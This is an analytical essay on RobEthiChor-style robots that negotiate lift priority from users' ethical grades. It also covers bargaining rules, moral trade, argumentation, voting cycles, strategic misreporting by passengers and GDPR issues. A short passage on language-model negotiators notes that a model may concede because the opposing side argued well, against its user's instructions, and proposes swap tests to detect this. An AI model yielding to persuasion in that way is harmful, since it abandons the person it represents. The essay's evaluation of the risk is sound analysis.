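Suppose Alice in the hospital case raises two grades by one step each, so that elderly people get 4 and non-native speakers get 3. She now scores Bob at 18 and herself at 17, so her robot would give way to him. Bob's grades haven't changed, so his robot would still give way to her. Each robot needs to disclose all five of its user's conditions before the other accepts. The robot that starts makes its fifth offer first, so its user goes ahead, even though the passengers and their morals are the same whichever robot starts.

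More generally, the robot that starts wins if it needs no more offers than the other. The passenger whose robot needs fewer offers goes first if that robot starts or if the numbers differ by enough. This favours people with one condition that the other user takes very seriously over people with several moderate ones. For example, a woman with a broken leg may win with her first offer while an elderly man with poor English and a tight connection is still on his second, even though she would have wanted him to go first had she known his full situation.

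Memon and colleagues report that the outcome for each pair in their tests was the same whichever robot started. But the tests used ten invented people, so we can't tell from them how often starting order would change the outcome for real users. It would do so more often among considerate users, since it matters only when each person gives more weight to the other's needs than to their own. The procedure also assumes that the starting roles are already assigned. If robots could choose, a manufacturer could give its customers an advantage by making its robots quicker to speak.

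One solution is for the winning robot to check, before it takes the lift, whether its own user would have given way after hearing everything. In the hospital case, when Bob's robot starts, Alice's robot would have to disclose her one remaining condition. If the check shows that each user would give way to the other, the robots could toss a coin. The check reduces privacy somewhat, but it removes the advantage of speaking first.

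### Agreement without compromise

Except when both would give way, the robots agree only if both profiles already favour the same passenger. The exchange of offers reveals whether they do, but it doesn't persuade either user or produce a compromise, because the lift can't be divided and the robots have nothing else to trade. If Alice and Bob each believe, by their own standards, that their own need is greater, RobEthiChor can only apply the fallback rule.

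Whether the robots agree therefore depends partly on how similar their users' grades are. If Alice and Bob had identical grades, their robots would always favour the same person, unless the scores tied. The robots disagree at the airport because Bob's grades average 3.5 for his own conditions and 2.25 for Alice's. This needn't be selfish, since people may understand a difficulty better when they live with it, and grade it higher for everybody. But the higher users grade their own kind of need compared with other people's, the more often the fallback rule will decide.

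Memon and colleagues suggest that grading from 1 to 5 may also have reduced the number of agreements in their tests, because it leaves little room for differences between offers. A finer scale would break ties, but it wouldn't help when each profile clearly favours its own user.

They also describe the rule as utilitarian, in the sense of seeking the greatest good for the greatest number, but that doesn't seem right. A utilitarian rule would add up what going first is worth to Alice and to Bob and look for the larger benefit. RobEthiChor never combines their utilities, so the robots have no way to settle a real disagreement.

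For long negotiations, Memon and colleagues suggest that robots could accept a lower utility as a deadline approaches, which would introduce some compromise. If both robots at the airport relaxed their demands by one point each round, Alice's would give way first, because it falls short by 3 points and Bob's by 5. But the result would depend on the size of each user's numbers, and a user who graded everything generously could hold out longer for no moral reason.

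### Tests on two robots

The researchers installed the negotiating software on two TurtleBot 4s, small wheeled robots that run on Raspberry Pi computers. The software sits on top of a robot's ordinary controller. When the controller detects that another robot needs the same lift or corridor, it calls the software to resolve the conflict, then continues or changes its plan according to the result. Existing robots can therefore use the software without a new controller, provided that their current one organises its work into goals, tasks and actions.

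Memon and colleagues wrote profiles for ten invented people, who form 45 pairs. They ran each pair four times at the airport and four times in the hospital, or 180 runs per context. Every pair gave the same result each time in a given place, so the repeated runs show that the software is reliable but add no new cases. The robots agreed for 35 of the 45 pairs at the airport (77.8 per cent) and 33 in the hospital (73.3 per cent). For 16 pairs, the result changed with the place, so the separate sets of grades made a practical difference.

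An agreement rate of about three-quarters is hard to interpret on its own. It depends on which people the researchers invented and how they graded them, so it doesn't predict the rate among real passengers. A higher rate wouldn't necessarily be better either, because a robot that always gave way would always reach agreement without representing anyone's preferences.

Negotiations took 0.67 seconds on average and 1.07 seconds at most, which is fast enough for a lift. They lasted four to nine rounds. By the paper's way of counting rounds, even the quickest winner disclosed at least four conditions, so winners usually had to reveal a good deal.

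To see how the procedure copes with larger profiles, the researchers generated random ones with 25 to 300 dispositions and varied how many were active. On the robots themselves, they tested profiles of up to 100 dispositions:

| Dispositions in the profile | 10% active | 50% active | 100% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.31 s | 1.35 s | 2.96 s |
| 50 | 0.62 s | 2.69 s | 6.27 s |
| 100 | 0.99 s | 5.27 s | 11.5 s |

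Negotiation time depends on how many conditions the robots disclose and hardly on the size of the profile. It grows almost in proportion to the number of rounds, at roughly a tenth of a second per round. Running the negotiation on an ordinary computer instead of on the robots cut the time by about half.

The researchers attribute the growth to network delay when exchanging offers. But a test message took less than three milliseconds for the round trip, so most of the delay presumably comes from the software that handles each message. The slowest settings are also unrealistic, since the invented passengers had at most eight active conditions and few travellers would have a hundred. If speed became a problem, the robots could disclose several conditions at once, though this would reduce privacy.

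### An answer key made from the same profiles

The robots' results matched the expected outcomes perfectly because both were based on the same profiles and conditions. One researcher worked out the expected outcomes by hand, and a second checked them independently. The test would therefore catch a programming mistake, such as adding the wrong grades or sending an offer twice, but it can't catch a mistake in the profiles, because that would change the expected outcomes as well.

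The two printed profiles suggest that such mistakes are possible. According to Alice's character card, people with visible health conditions should get support first, but her airport grade for injured people is 2, lower than her 3 for people with anxiety or crowd stress. The card also lists unaccompanied minors among those she would help first, but her highest airport grade is for "an accompanied minor". This is probably a wording error, but if it isn't, her robot favours accompanied children instead of the unaccompanied ones she meant. In either case, the software could still match the answer key perfectly.

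Correct software would also have scored 100 per cent if the researchers had filled in every grade at random and worked out the expected outcomes from those grades, even though the profile would then have borne no relation to its user. Memon and colleagues conclude that the robots behaved in a way that respects ethical preferences, but the results show this only for the preferences the researchers wrote down.

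A better test would set the correct answers independently of the grades. Someone who had seen only the character cards could decide how each encounter should end, which would show whether the grades capture what the cards describe. Testing whether the grades capture what people believe would require real users to grade their own dispositions and then, on another day, judge about twenty complete encounters between themselves and other travellers. The researchers could then count how often each user's robot made the choice the user endorsed.

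They should also load each robot with a different user's grades and count again. If Alice agrees with a robot that uses Bob's profile almost as often as with one that uses hers, her personal grades add little, and an airport could use one shared profile instead. This may well happen, because in the kidney study described earlier, models of different people agreed almost as often as models of the same person from different sessions. If passengers resemble those participants, a personal profile would help mainly in the few encounters where people's priorities differ, so the twenty test cases should include plenty of them.

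## Other negotiation rules and what each needs from the numbers

RobEthiChor's robots can't compromise, because each can only claim the lift or give it up. Under other rules, robots can trade several things at once, ask their users a question, argue about the facts, or let a third party propose a solution. These rules also differ in what they require from Alice's profile, and some require less than the ratio scale needed for adding grades.

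### Nash bargaining over a lift and a charger

Suppose Alice and Bob both want the next lift and the only available charger. Alice values the lift at 6 and the charger at 4, while Bob values them at 3 and 7. If the robots don't agree, they toss one coin for the lift and another for the charger. Each passenger then has an even chance of getting each one, which is worth (6 + 4)/2 = 5 to Alice and (3 + 7)/2 = 5 to Bob.

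| Agreement | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob | Alice's gain over the coins | Bob's gain over the coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gets both | 10 | 0 | +5 | −5 |
| Alice gets the lift, Bob the charger | 6 | 7 | +1 | +2 |
| Alice gets the charger, Bob the lift | 4 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Bob gets both | 0 | 10 | −5 | +5 |

Giving the lift to Alice and the charger to Bob is the only deal that benefits both. To find it, the robots only need to know which item each passenger prefers. Tossing coins for the items gives each passenger half of their total value on average, so a passenger who is certain to get their preferred item does better. Alice could value the lift at 9 and the charger at 1, or the lift at 5.1 and the charger at 4.9, and the deal would still suit her. This assumes that having both items is worth the sum of having each, and that neither passenger minds taking a risk.

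When several agreements would benefit both sides, the robots need a way to choose among them. The mathematician John Nash proposed one in 1950. His rule picks the agreement with the largest value of

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B),

where u_A and u_B are what the agreement is worth to Alice and Bob, and d_A and d_B are what the fallback is worth to them. The rule considers only agreements that leave neither side worse off than the fallback. A programmer who forgot that condition would get a strange result here, because giving Alice the charger and Bob the lift has a product of (−1) × (−2) = 2, the same as the deal that helps them both.

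Suppose the charger is free for an hour and the robots can also split the time. If Alice gets the lift and ten minutes of charging, the deal is worth about 6.67 to her and 5.83 to Bob. Their gains are 1.67 and 0.83, and the product is 1.39. If Bob gets the full hour instead, the product is 2, so the Nash rule picks that deal over this split.

If Bob's app had used numbers twice as large, the products would be 2.78 and 4, and the same deal would win. Doubling one person's numbers doubles every product, so it can't change which is largest. Adding a constant to the worth of every outcome makes no difference either, because it raises u and d equally. The rule therefore needs only an interval scale for each person, and the robots don't have to decide whether one of Alice's points equals one of Bob's. Adding up the two passengers' values would require that comparison.

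Nash's argument assumes that the numbers describe choices between gambles, which grades for moral importance don't do. To get suitable numbers, the app would have to ask Alice whether she would rather have the charger for certain or some chance of the lift. If she values the lift at 6 and the charger at 4, she should be indifferent when that chance is two in three.

The result also depends heavily on the fallback. If the fallback were first come, first served, and Bob had reached both the lift and the charger first, he would already have both and his robot would have no reason to trade. If only the lift is in dispute and the fallback is a coin toss, every agreement that helps one passenger hurts the other, so there is no agreement for the Nash rule to select. The Nash rule suits encounters with at least two things to divide and a fallback that both users would accept as fair.

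### Trading on moral differences

Alice and Bob might swap a lift for a charger purely for convenience, but differences in people's moral views can also make trade possible. Ord (2015) calls this moral trade in his paper of the same name.

In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat because he finds it slightly more convenient. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Paul still thinks animals don't matter morally, but he thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth a small inconvenience. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

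Robots could make similar deals for their users. Suppose Bob cares a lot about families with small children, and Alice cares about people who depend on electric wheelchairs. Alice's robot could agree to let families go first at lifts if Bob's robot leaves charging points free for wheelchair users. Both users would then think the airport had become a better place, even though neither gains personally.

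Two people can trade even when they are on opposite sides of an issue. Ord describes Rebecca, who plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher, who plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their gifts would largely cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead. This can work even if each is biased towards their own side. If each believes that their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each values the two opposed gifts together at $500 for their own cause. Both then prefer sending $2,000 to Oxfam as long as each thinks a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as at their own charity.

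People have made such trades. During the 2000 and 2004 American presidential elections, websites let thousands of voters offer to swap votes with people in other states. For example, an Al Gore supporter in a safe state could vote for Ralph Nader in exchange for a Nader supporter in a swing state voting for Gore. A website for cancelling out donations to opposing parties closed in 2012 before anybody had used it to trade.

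According to Ord, finding a deal that both parties prefer to the default requires only that each can say which of two options is better. Lotteries and side payments also require the size of the difference between options to be meaningful. He imagines two people who plan to spend Sunday working on separate moral projects but would achieve more together. Working alone is worth 5 to each, while working together is worth 9 to the person whose project they choose and 4 to the other. Neither will agree to join the other's project, because 4 is less than 5. A coin toss to choose the project is worth 6.5 to each. If they meet every week, they can take turns instead.

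The person whose project they choose could also compensate the other, for instance by redirecting some charitable donations to a cause the other prefers. Ord argues that this will usually be better for both than a lottery. At an airport, taking turns would suit staff or commuters who meet at the same lift every morning. The airport has good reason to forbid passengers from paying each other, because a rich passenger could otherwise pay to go ahead of an injured one.

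Better measurement can't remove some of the limits on moral trade. Ord points out that nobody can agree to do something they consider forbidden. If Alice thinks it is always wrong to go ahead of somebody in a medical emergency, her robot must treat that as a veto and not bargain over it. Both sides also need to trust each other. Victoria can't watch what Paul eats, although they could each deposit money that they would lose by breaking the deal. Robots that exchange a lift for a charger on the spot mostly avoid this problem. Paul would find it much harder to know whether Victoria would have given the money anyway, and Ord thinks contracts can't help with that.

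Two users may also approve of a deal that is bad for somebody else. If Alice and Bob agree to share the lift and the charger between them, a third passenger who needed the charger gets no say.

### When to ask the user again

Bargaining works badly if a robot isn't sure what its user wants. The robot can ask her, but each question takes time and attention. *An Automated Negotiation Agent for Permission Management*, by Baarslag, Alan and colleagues, addresses this problem in agents that negotiate over personal data. It starts from the complaint that people have little control over how others use their data.

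A standard rule from search theory shows how an agent can weigh a question's cost against its benefit. The agent gives each deal it is unsure about an index, z, which satisfies

cost of asking = average of max(u − z, 0),

where u is what the deal might turn out to be worth. It asks about the deal with the highest index, and stops once the best deal it already knows is worth more than every remaining index.

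Suppose Alice's robot has a deal worth 6 to her, and another that is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2. If asking her about the uncertain deal lowers her payoff by 1 point, that deal's index is 8, because half of (10 − 8) is 1. The index is more than 6, so the robot should ask. If asking lowers her payoff by 3 points, the index falls to 4 and the robot should take the deal it has.

This needs an interval scale that measures both the burden of a question and the benefits. The designer must therefore decide how many points ten seconds of Alice's attention is worth. Minutes of waiting could be the unit for both. The agent doesn't make comparisons between people, because it weighs only the burdens and benefits to its own user.

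Filipczuk, Baarslag and colleagues (2022), in *Automated privacy negotiations with preference uncertainty*, designed an agent that ranks offers by an index and has a rule for when to stop. They tested it on 132 students at the University of Southampton, who negotiated over real data on their own phones. The students could share their contacts, text messages, list of installed apps, photos and browsing history in return for points, which determined a payment of between £5 and £10. They believed that whatever they shared would appear on a public website, and learnt only afterwards that the researchers had never published it.

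The student's agent proposes a set of permissions, and the service's agent replies with an offer of points. When the agents have finished, the student sees the deal and either accepts it or changes the permissions and requests a new quote, with a 10-point penalty. Rejecting one deal for another shows the agent which the student values more, so every correction also serves as a paired choice. Each student went through eight such rounds.

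The researchers divided the students into four groups of 33. One group could only accept or reject a fixed offer. Another negotiated by hand, starting from random settings. The third had an agent that started from data on other people and then learnt from each student's decisions. The fourth had an agent that used a short questionnaire to sort students into three privacy types, then moved them between types according to how much they shared.

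Students who could negotiate shared their data more than 2.5 times as often as those who could only take or leave an offer. Much of this increase seems to come from the ability to adjust the offer, with or without an agent. Students shared their list of apps 3.5 times as often when they negotiated by hand, and nearly four times as often with the type-based agent. The agent may have made more difference for text messages, which students shared almost twice as often by hand and nearly three times as often with the agent.

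Students regretted about 16 per cent of their decisions to share, and the rate didn't differ significantly between the groups. Filipczuk and colleagues count this in favour of negotiation, but people who share 2.5 times as often and regret the same proportion have about 2.5 times as many regrets.

The agents predicted what students wanted only moderately well. Students kept 65.2 per cent of the settings that the type-based agent proposed and 58.9 per cent of those from the individual agent. They kept 60.8 per cent of the random settings, partly because people tend to leave defaults alone. With five settings in each round, students made about one fewer correction every four or five rounds with the type-based agent than with random settings. The individual agent improved over successive rounds and overtook the type-based one in the seventh. This suggests starting with types and moving to individual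 learning once there is enough data, which Filipczuk and colleagues also recommend.

*Automated Negotiations under User Preference Uncertainty* (Tsimpoukis, Baarslag and colleagues, 2018) uses linear programming, which finds numbers that satisfy a list of constraints, to estimate a user's utilities from a partial ranking. Filipczuk and colleagues chose an approximate method instead because their agent has to cope with people who contradict themselves, and one mistaken answer can leave no set of weights that satisfies all the constraints.

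Asking again would suit Alice while she is planning her trip or waiting at check-in, when a question is little trouble to her. The payments are a poor model for the lift. Autili and colleagues object that agents of this kind treat privacy as something to exchange for money, and Alice's views about injured people are not something she would sell.

### Arguments instead of totals

Robots could also exchange reasons and work out which reasons survive criticism. This approach uses *formal argumentation*, which represents a dispute as a set of arguments and records which ones attack which others.

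Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, apply it to a house whose sensors detect a child smoking marijuana. The house can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the police as well. The family, the manufacturer and the law each supply rules in advance, and attach a value such as privacy to each rule. Together with the sensors, they produce five arguments:

- The parents argue that this is bad behaviour, so the house should alert them and leave the police out of it. Their values are health, responsibility and autonomy.
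- The law's argument is that the behaviour is illegal, so the house should alert the police. Its values are health and legality.
- The manufacturer argues that it should treat its customers well and not report them unless the law requires it. Its values are good treatment of customers and privacy.
- The child argues that smoking for a medical purpose isn't illegal.
- The sensors supply evidence that the smoking is recreational.

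The child's argument attacks the law's, but the sensors' evidence defeats the child's argument. The law's argument still conflicts with those of the parents and the manufacturer. A set of arguments is acceptable if none of them attacks another and together they counter every attack from outside the set. Two such sets remain. Both contain the sensors' evidence, along with either the law's argument or those of the parents and the manufacturer.

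To choose between the two sets, Liao and colleagues assume a ranking of the values, from highest to lowest: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good treatment of customers, and health. They then offer two ways to compare sets. Under the *democratic principle*, one set is at least as good as a second if, for every value in the second, the first contains a value that ranks at least as high. The law's side contains legality, so the house calls the police. Under the *elitist principle*, one set is at least as good as a second if the second contains a value that ranks no higher than any value in the first. Both sides include health, so each is at least as good as the other and the dispute remains unresolved.

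Whether the house calls the police may therefore depend on a technical choice that few families would hear about. With a complete ranking like this one, the democratic principle is also cruder than its name suggests, because it compares only the highest value on each side. If responsibility ranked above legality, the house would tell the parents and not the police, whatever other values were at stake.

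The method needs only an order, so nobody has to say how much more legality matters than privacy. But a single ranking still compares the stakeholders, since it places the parents' autonomy below the law's legality. In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) drop the fixed ranking because people may not agree on one, and they also reject majority rule. Their program first puts the stakeholders' arguments together and checks whether they settle the dispute. If they don't, it combines the stakeholders' rules, which can produce arguments that no stakeholder could have made alone. As a last resort, it applies rules about whose view takes precedence in a given context, for example that the law prevails when somebody's life is in danger.

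Their smart speaker example shows how combining rules can help. The manufacturer's rules count being registered in Norway as doing business there. The legal rules require companies that do business in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the European data protection law. The conclusion that this manufacturer must comply follows only when the two sets of rules are combined. That conclusion counts against another of the manufacturer's rules, under which the speaker collects data without permission when it detects a serious danger.

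At the lift, argument would help most when a claim is based on a mistake. Suppose Bob's robot argues that he should go first because his flight is boarding, but Alice's robot finds that the flight is an hour late. Bob's argument fails, so Alice goes first because of her injury, and the robots don't have to add up points. If the flight is boarding, both arguments stand, and the robots need a ranking, a precedence rule or a coin toss to choose between them.

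Arguments also make decisions easier to explain. The house can tell the child that it rejected the medical defence because of what the sensors detected. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) makes a similar point, that argumentation helps people follow a program's logic because it conveys a sense of cause. But somebody has to write the rules beforehand. Liao and colleagues accept that their program can handle only the kinds of situation stakeholders foresaw, and that it may still end with two equally justified answers. Argumentation therefore suits hospitals and other institutions that already have written rules and must account for their decisions, but it is less useful for two strangers whose needs are real and nearly equal.

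### Bargaining from written instructions

A language model could negotiate for Alice without any grades. She might write, "Let anyone in pain go ahead of me, unless I'm about to miss my flight," and the model would use this to negotiate with Bob's model and decide when to give way.

Alice doesn't have to supply any numbers, but the trade-offs remain. She hasn't specified in her sentence whether a sore knee counts as pain, or whether "about to miss my flight" means ten minutes or forty. The model fills these gaps based on its training, so part of Alice's profile comes from whoever trained it. A grade of 3 may be crude, but Alice can see and change it.

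A designer should therefore check how faithfully the model follows instructions before letting it negotiate. The app could show Alice twelve pairs of passengers, have the model predict her choices from her paragraph alone, and compare the predictions with her answers. If they differ, the app can ask her to add a sentence. In the experiments by Li and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4 predicted people's moral answers about as well from a paragraph they wrote as from a five-minute interview, so a paragraph is a reasonable place to start.

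Unlike prediction, negotiation carries the risk that a model may concede because the other side argued well, even though the facts don't justify conceding under Alice's instructions. If Bob can afford a more capable model than Alice can, he may get the lift more often for that reason alone. RobEthiChor's summed rule avoids this risk because a claim adds the same number of points however well it is phrased.

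Developers can test whether a stronger model gives its passenger an advantage by running every encounter twice and swapping the models between runs. If the passenger with the stronger model gets the lift in 60 of 100 encounters, that may be because those passengers had better claims. But if the swap changes who gets the lift in 20 encounters, the choice of model probably decided many of those 20. They should also repeat some encounters without swapping, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

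A language model is safest here when it only translates and a fixed rule makes the decision. It can turn Alice's paragraph into grades and exceptions for her to approve, and the result of a negotiation into an explanation she can read. Free negotiation between models makes more sense when the possible deals are too varied to list in advance, as when a large family group is deciding who takes which seat, bag and lift. Even then, Alice should set some limits that her model can't bargain away.

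### Three passengers and one lift

All the lift encounters so far have involved two people. With three, agreements between pairs may not fit together. Suppose Alice is injured, Bob is elderly, and Elena is anxious in crowds. For this example, they have the following grades:

| Grades given by | Injured (Alice) | Elderly (Bob) | Anxious in crowds (Elena) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Bob | 2 | 3 | 4 |
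| Elena | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Under RobEthiChor's rule, Alice gives way to Bob because she rates his age above her injury. Bob gives way to Elena, and Elena gives way to Alice. Each pair agrees on who should go first, but the agreements form a cycle, so nobody gets into the lift.

If the robots settle the matter two at a time, with the winner meeting the remaining passenger, the order of the meetings decides the outcome, because whoever sits out the first meeting always gets the lift. When Alice and Bob meet first, Bob wins and then gives way to Elena. When Bob and Elena meet first, Elena wins and then gives way to Alice.

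Such circles are probably uncommon. Each passenger can rank three claims in six ways, which makes 216 combinations for three passengers, and only two of these produce a perfect circle. Disagreement is a bigger problem. One passenger reaches a clear agreement with both of the others to go first in only 54 combinations, or a quarter, compared with half of the combinations for two passengers and two claims. In the other 160 three-passenger combinations, at least one pair both refuse or both give way. Real passengers' rankings are likely to be more alike than random ones, so they should agree more often than this.

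The obvious alternative is a majority vote between each pair of passengers, which needs only a ranking from each voter. But this doesn't produce a winner among Alice, Bob and Elena, because two of the three voters rank Bob above Alice, two rank Elena above Bob, and two rank Alice above Elena. This is called a *Condorcet cycle*. Giving points for each place in the ranking also leaves all three passengers tied. The only fair solution here seems to be a random draw.

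Voting is more useful in larger groups, but the result can depend on the method. Suppose five people rank a man who is late for his flight, an injured woman and an elderly man by who should go first. Three voters rank them in that order. The other two put the injured woman first, the elderly man second and the late man last. Under majority rule the late man wins, because three of the five put him first. Under the *Borda count*, which gives 2 points for first place and 1 for second, the injured woman wins with 7 points to the late man's 6. The Borda count favours people whom most voters rank fairly high, while majority rule can choose someone whom a minority strongly opposes.

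The Borda count also treats the step from first to second place as equal to the step from second to third, for every voter. No questionnaire has shown that these steps are equal. Treating them as equal is a decision that everybody should have the same influence, as is giving every user 100 points to divide. Voting is therefore better suited to setting shared rules, such as which groups get priority in a terminal, than to settling a single encounter in which the voters are also the candidates.

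In *mediation*, a program that belongs to none of the passengers collects their preferences and proposes an outcome, which each robot can accept or refuse. The program can extend the Nash rule to three people by multiplying their three gains, which still doesn't require comparing gains between people. It can also use rankings alone to look for an arrangement that all three prefer to a random draw. But the passengers have to reveal more to the program than they would to one another, and they need to trust whoever runs it.

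Autili and colleagues argue that negotiation itself raises ethical questions, such as who takes part, how the system represents them and what they must disclose. In their example of a drone that monitors the environment, nearby residents have an interest in where it flies even if they have no device to negotiate for them. A mediator could include a standing representative for such people, as long as somebody accountable decides what that representative asks for. Autili and colleagues leave open how to do this without making the negotiation too slow.

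Mediation is the most promising of these methods for a few passengers at a lift, because a mediator can ask about things the robots' claims leave out. If Elena would rather ride alone in the last lift than squeeze into the first, the mediator can put her last. That breaks the circle, and Alice has already agreed to let Bob go ahead of her.

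## Misreporting, privacy and preferences that harm others

A mediator's proposal can be no better than the information passengers supply, and the same is true for two robots at a lift. Passengers can lie about their conditions or grades, and telling the truth may require them to reveal more than they would like. Some people also honestly hold views that are unfair to others.

### What a lie is worth

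In the hospital case, Bob no longer has to yield if he raises his grade for elderly people from 1 to 2. The case instead goes to the fallback rule, which favours him if he arrived first.

The higher grade never puts him at a disadvantage later. When Bob meets another elderly passenger, it adds the same amount to both claims, so it can't make his robot give way. Lowering his grade for pregnant people is equally safe, since he will never be pregnant. Raising his grade for a temporary condition is riskier. If he does this for injured people while his leg hurts and forgets to change it back, his robot will give way to them more often once he has recovered.

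A person can gain more by claiming a false condition than by misreporting a grade. Suppose Bob ticks "crowd stress", which Alice grades at 3. By her grades, his claim rises from 16 to 19, which beats her 17, so her robot gives way. By his own grades, his claim rises to 14, which ties with hers, so his robot no longer gives way. Bob may not even think of this as lying, because the character card that Memon and colleagues wrote for him describes him growing anxious as the waiting area fills up, although they left crowd stress off his list of conditions.

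Some people have no reason to misstate their grades. If Bob sincerely wants the stronger claim to win, judged by his own grades, then honest grades make his robot give way when he would want it to. The exception is when both passengers would give way, because the starting order can then decide the outcome. But Bob might still feel justified in exaggerating his conditions if he is convinced that he ought to go first. At the airport, each passenger's grades favour their own claim. Bob could break the deadlock by falsely claiming a mobility problem, which Alice grades at 4. That would raise his claim from 10 to 14 by her grades, above her own 13.

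### What mechanism design rules out

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people have no reason to misreport. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

The best-known limit is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. It covers rules that choose a single outcome from people's rankings, without using chance or restricting which rankings people may hold. If such a rule can produce at least three outcomes, either one person always decides or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting.

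Two passengers and one lift give only two outcomes, so the theorem doesn't apply. An app could ask each passenger who should go first, follow their answers if they agree, and otherwise use first come, first served. Nobody could gain by lying. But a selfish passenger would answer "me", which is honest in the theorem's sense because it reports what the passenger wants, even if they think the other person should go first. Strategyproof rules therefore can't make a selfish Bob act on moral views he would rather ignore.

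With three passengers, the theorem does apply. In the earlier Borda count example, five voters gave the injured woman 7 points and the late man 6. Three of those voters had ranked the late man first and the injured woman second. If one of them falsely ranks her last, she ties with him at 6 points. If two do so, he wins 6 to 5. Asking for grades instead of rankings doesn't solve this, because Gibbard proved a more general version of the theorem that covers grades.

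The program can remove the incentive to lie by drawing one passenger at random and following her ranking. Lying can only hurt a passenger when she is drawn and makes no difference otherwise. The drawback is that one selfish or eccentric ranking may decide the outcome for everyone.

Misreporting also affects shared profiles. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* studies what happens when a program averages the moral weights of a majority and a minority who disagree. It finds that even if everyone reports honestly, the minority wins a smaller share of the disputed cases than its share of the population. If both groups misreport strategically, they may never settle on stable reports. If they do reach reports that neither has a reason to change, the majority wins every disputed case.

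An airport that sets default grades can reduce the problem by using the median, because users whose grades are already above the median can't raise it by exaggerating. Suppose five users grade injured people at 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. If one of the users who chose 4 changes it to 5, the average rises from 3 to 3.2 but the median stays at 3.

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) prove a second theorem, about trade between one seller and one buyer of a single object, each of whom knows only their own valuation. In general, no rule can meet all three of these conditions without an outside subsidy: honest reporting is in both parties' interest, neither expects to lose by taking part, and the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

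Suppose the airport let passengers sell their places in line at a price halfway between the values the buyer and seller report. Bob is first in line, and his place is worth €2 to him and €6 to Alice, so honest reports give a price of €4. If Bob claims it is worth €5 to him, the price rises to €5.50. But if Alice also misreports, claiming it is worth only €4.50 to her, her reported value is below Bob's, so the program arranges no sale and they miss a trade that would have helped them both.

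The theorem doesn't apply directly to RobEthiChor, whose robots exchange no money. Figueroa (2026) notes in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* that payments are central to most of the negotiations economists have in mind, such as mergers and labour contracts. The theorem also assumes that each side's valuation is independent of the other's, whereas Alice's willingness to give way depends on Bob's condition. The theorem is mainly a reason not to expect a market in places to fix dishonest claims.

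### Checking claims and making them costly

Neither theorem covers lies about facts, but an airport can sometimes check those facts. Boarding times are already on record, and an assistance desk could issue a signed digital certificate confirming that the holder has a medical need without disclosing what the need is.

Some conditions are hard to document. If the hospital ignored crowd stress and emotional distress for that reason, Alice could no longer claim either, and Bob could no longer claim distress. Their claims would then tie at 10 by Bob's grades, and his robot would not give way, although nobody had lied. A lie at a lift only delays someone by a few minutes, so it seems better to check emergencies there and trust people about the rest than to make a frightened passenger prove they are frightened. Allocating kidneys requires stricter checks.

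A limited budget of points stops users from giving everything a 5, but it doesn't stop a selfish user from favouring himself. Bob can take points from pregnancy, which he will never experience, and add them to old age. Budgets work better when robots trade several things, because any points Bob adds to the charger must come from the lift. An airport could also limit how often people claim priority, say to twenty times a month, so that using a claim on a trivial matter leaves fewer for serious ones. Someone with a chronic illness would run out first, so she would need a larger allowance and some proof of her illness.

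Repeated dealings provide another check on misreporting. Staff who share a service lift every morning will notice if one colleague's robot never gives way, and can set their own robots to stop giving way to it. Airport passengers rarely meet twice, so a central record could replace personal memory, but Memon and colleagues have the robots destroy the offers they exchange to protect confidentiality. A compromise is to store only how often each user has claimed priority and given way, without the reasons. Even that record could mislead, since an injured passenger will, with good reason, claim priority more often than a healthy one.

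### What the robots reveal

By the time Alice wins in the hospital, her robot has disclosed all five of her conditions. Bob's robot has disclosed four of his if Alice's robot started, or all five if Bob's did.

A failed negotiation reveals even more. At the airport, each robot discloses all four of its user's conditions and neither gives way, so the fallback rule decides by order of arrival, which requires none of this information. Every failure reveals both users' full lists, because the robots quit only when both have run out of conditions. A dishonest user could exploit this by having his robot refuse every offer, which would collect the full list from any robot that doesn't give way first.

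The profiles stay private, but Alice's robot starts with the condition she grades highest, so the order of its offers reveals how she ranks her conditions. If she turns down a claim based on old age, the other side also learns that she doesn't think it outweighs everything on her own list. A random order would hide her ranking, but her robot might then disclose more conditions before winning.

Users may withhold any condition, but they can lose the corridor by doing so. To hide her pregnancy, Alice would also have to hide her pre-natal care, which would lower her claim from 14 points to 7 by Bob's grades. A small design change would let her hide the pregnancy and keep 11 points. Bob's robot scores dispositions, so Alice's robot could send the label "general medical needs" without giving pre-natal care as the reason. She would still lose to Bob's 13, but 11 points would be enough in many other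 encounters.

### Health data and moral beliefs in law

Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, forbids organisations to process certain kinds of personal data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The protected kinds include data about health and data that reveal religious or philosophical beliefs.

Alice's list of conditions is clearly health data. It is less clear whether her grades count as data about philosophical beliefs, which the GDPR doesn't define. A single grade, such as a 2 for people travelling with pets, hardly seems to reveal such a belief. But her whole profile may show that she gives priority to unborn children or members of her own faith. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the extra protection also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, so a careful designer should treat the entire profile as sensitive.

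Consent must also be free. Alice can't freely consent if she needs the robot wheelchair to reach her gate and can get it only by uploading a profile, so the airport has to offer it without one. The GDPR also requires organisations to collect only the data they need for their purpose. Disclosing one condition at a time follows that principle when it leads to an early agreement, but it is hard to defend when the robots reveal everything and then ignore the information.

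Privacy laws differ in other countries. In the United States, the main federal medical privacy law, HIPAA, applies to healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it would generally not cover an airport's app.

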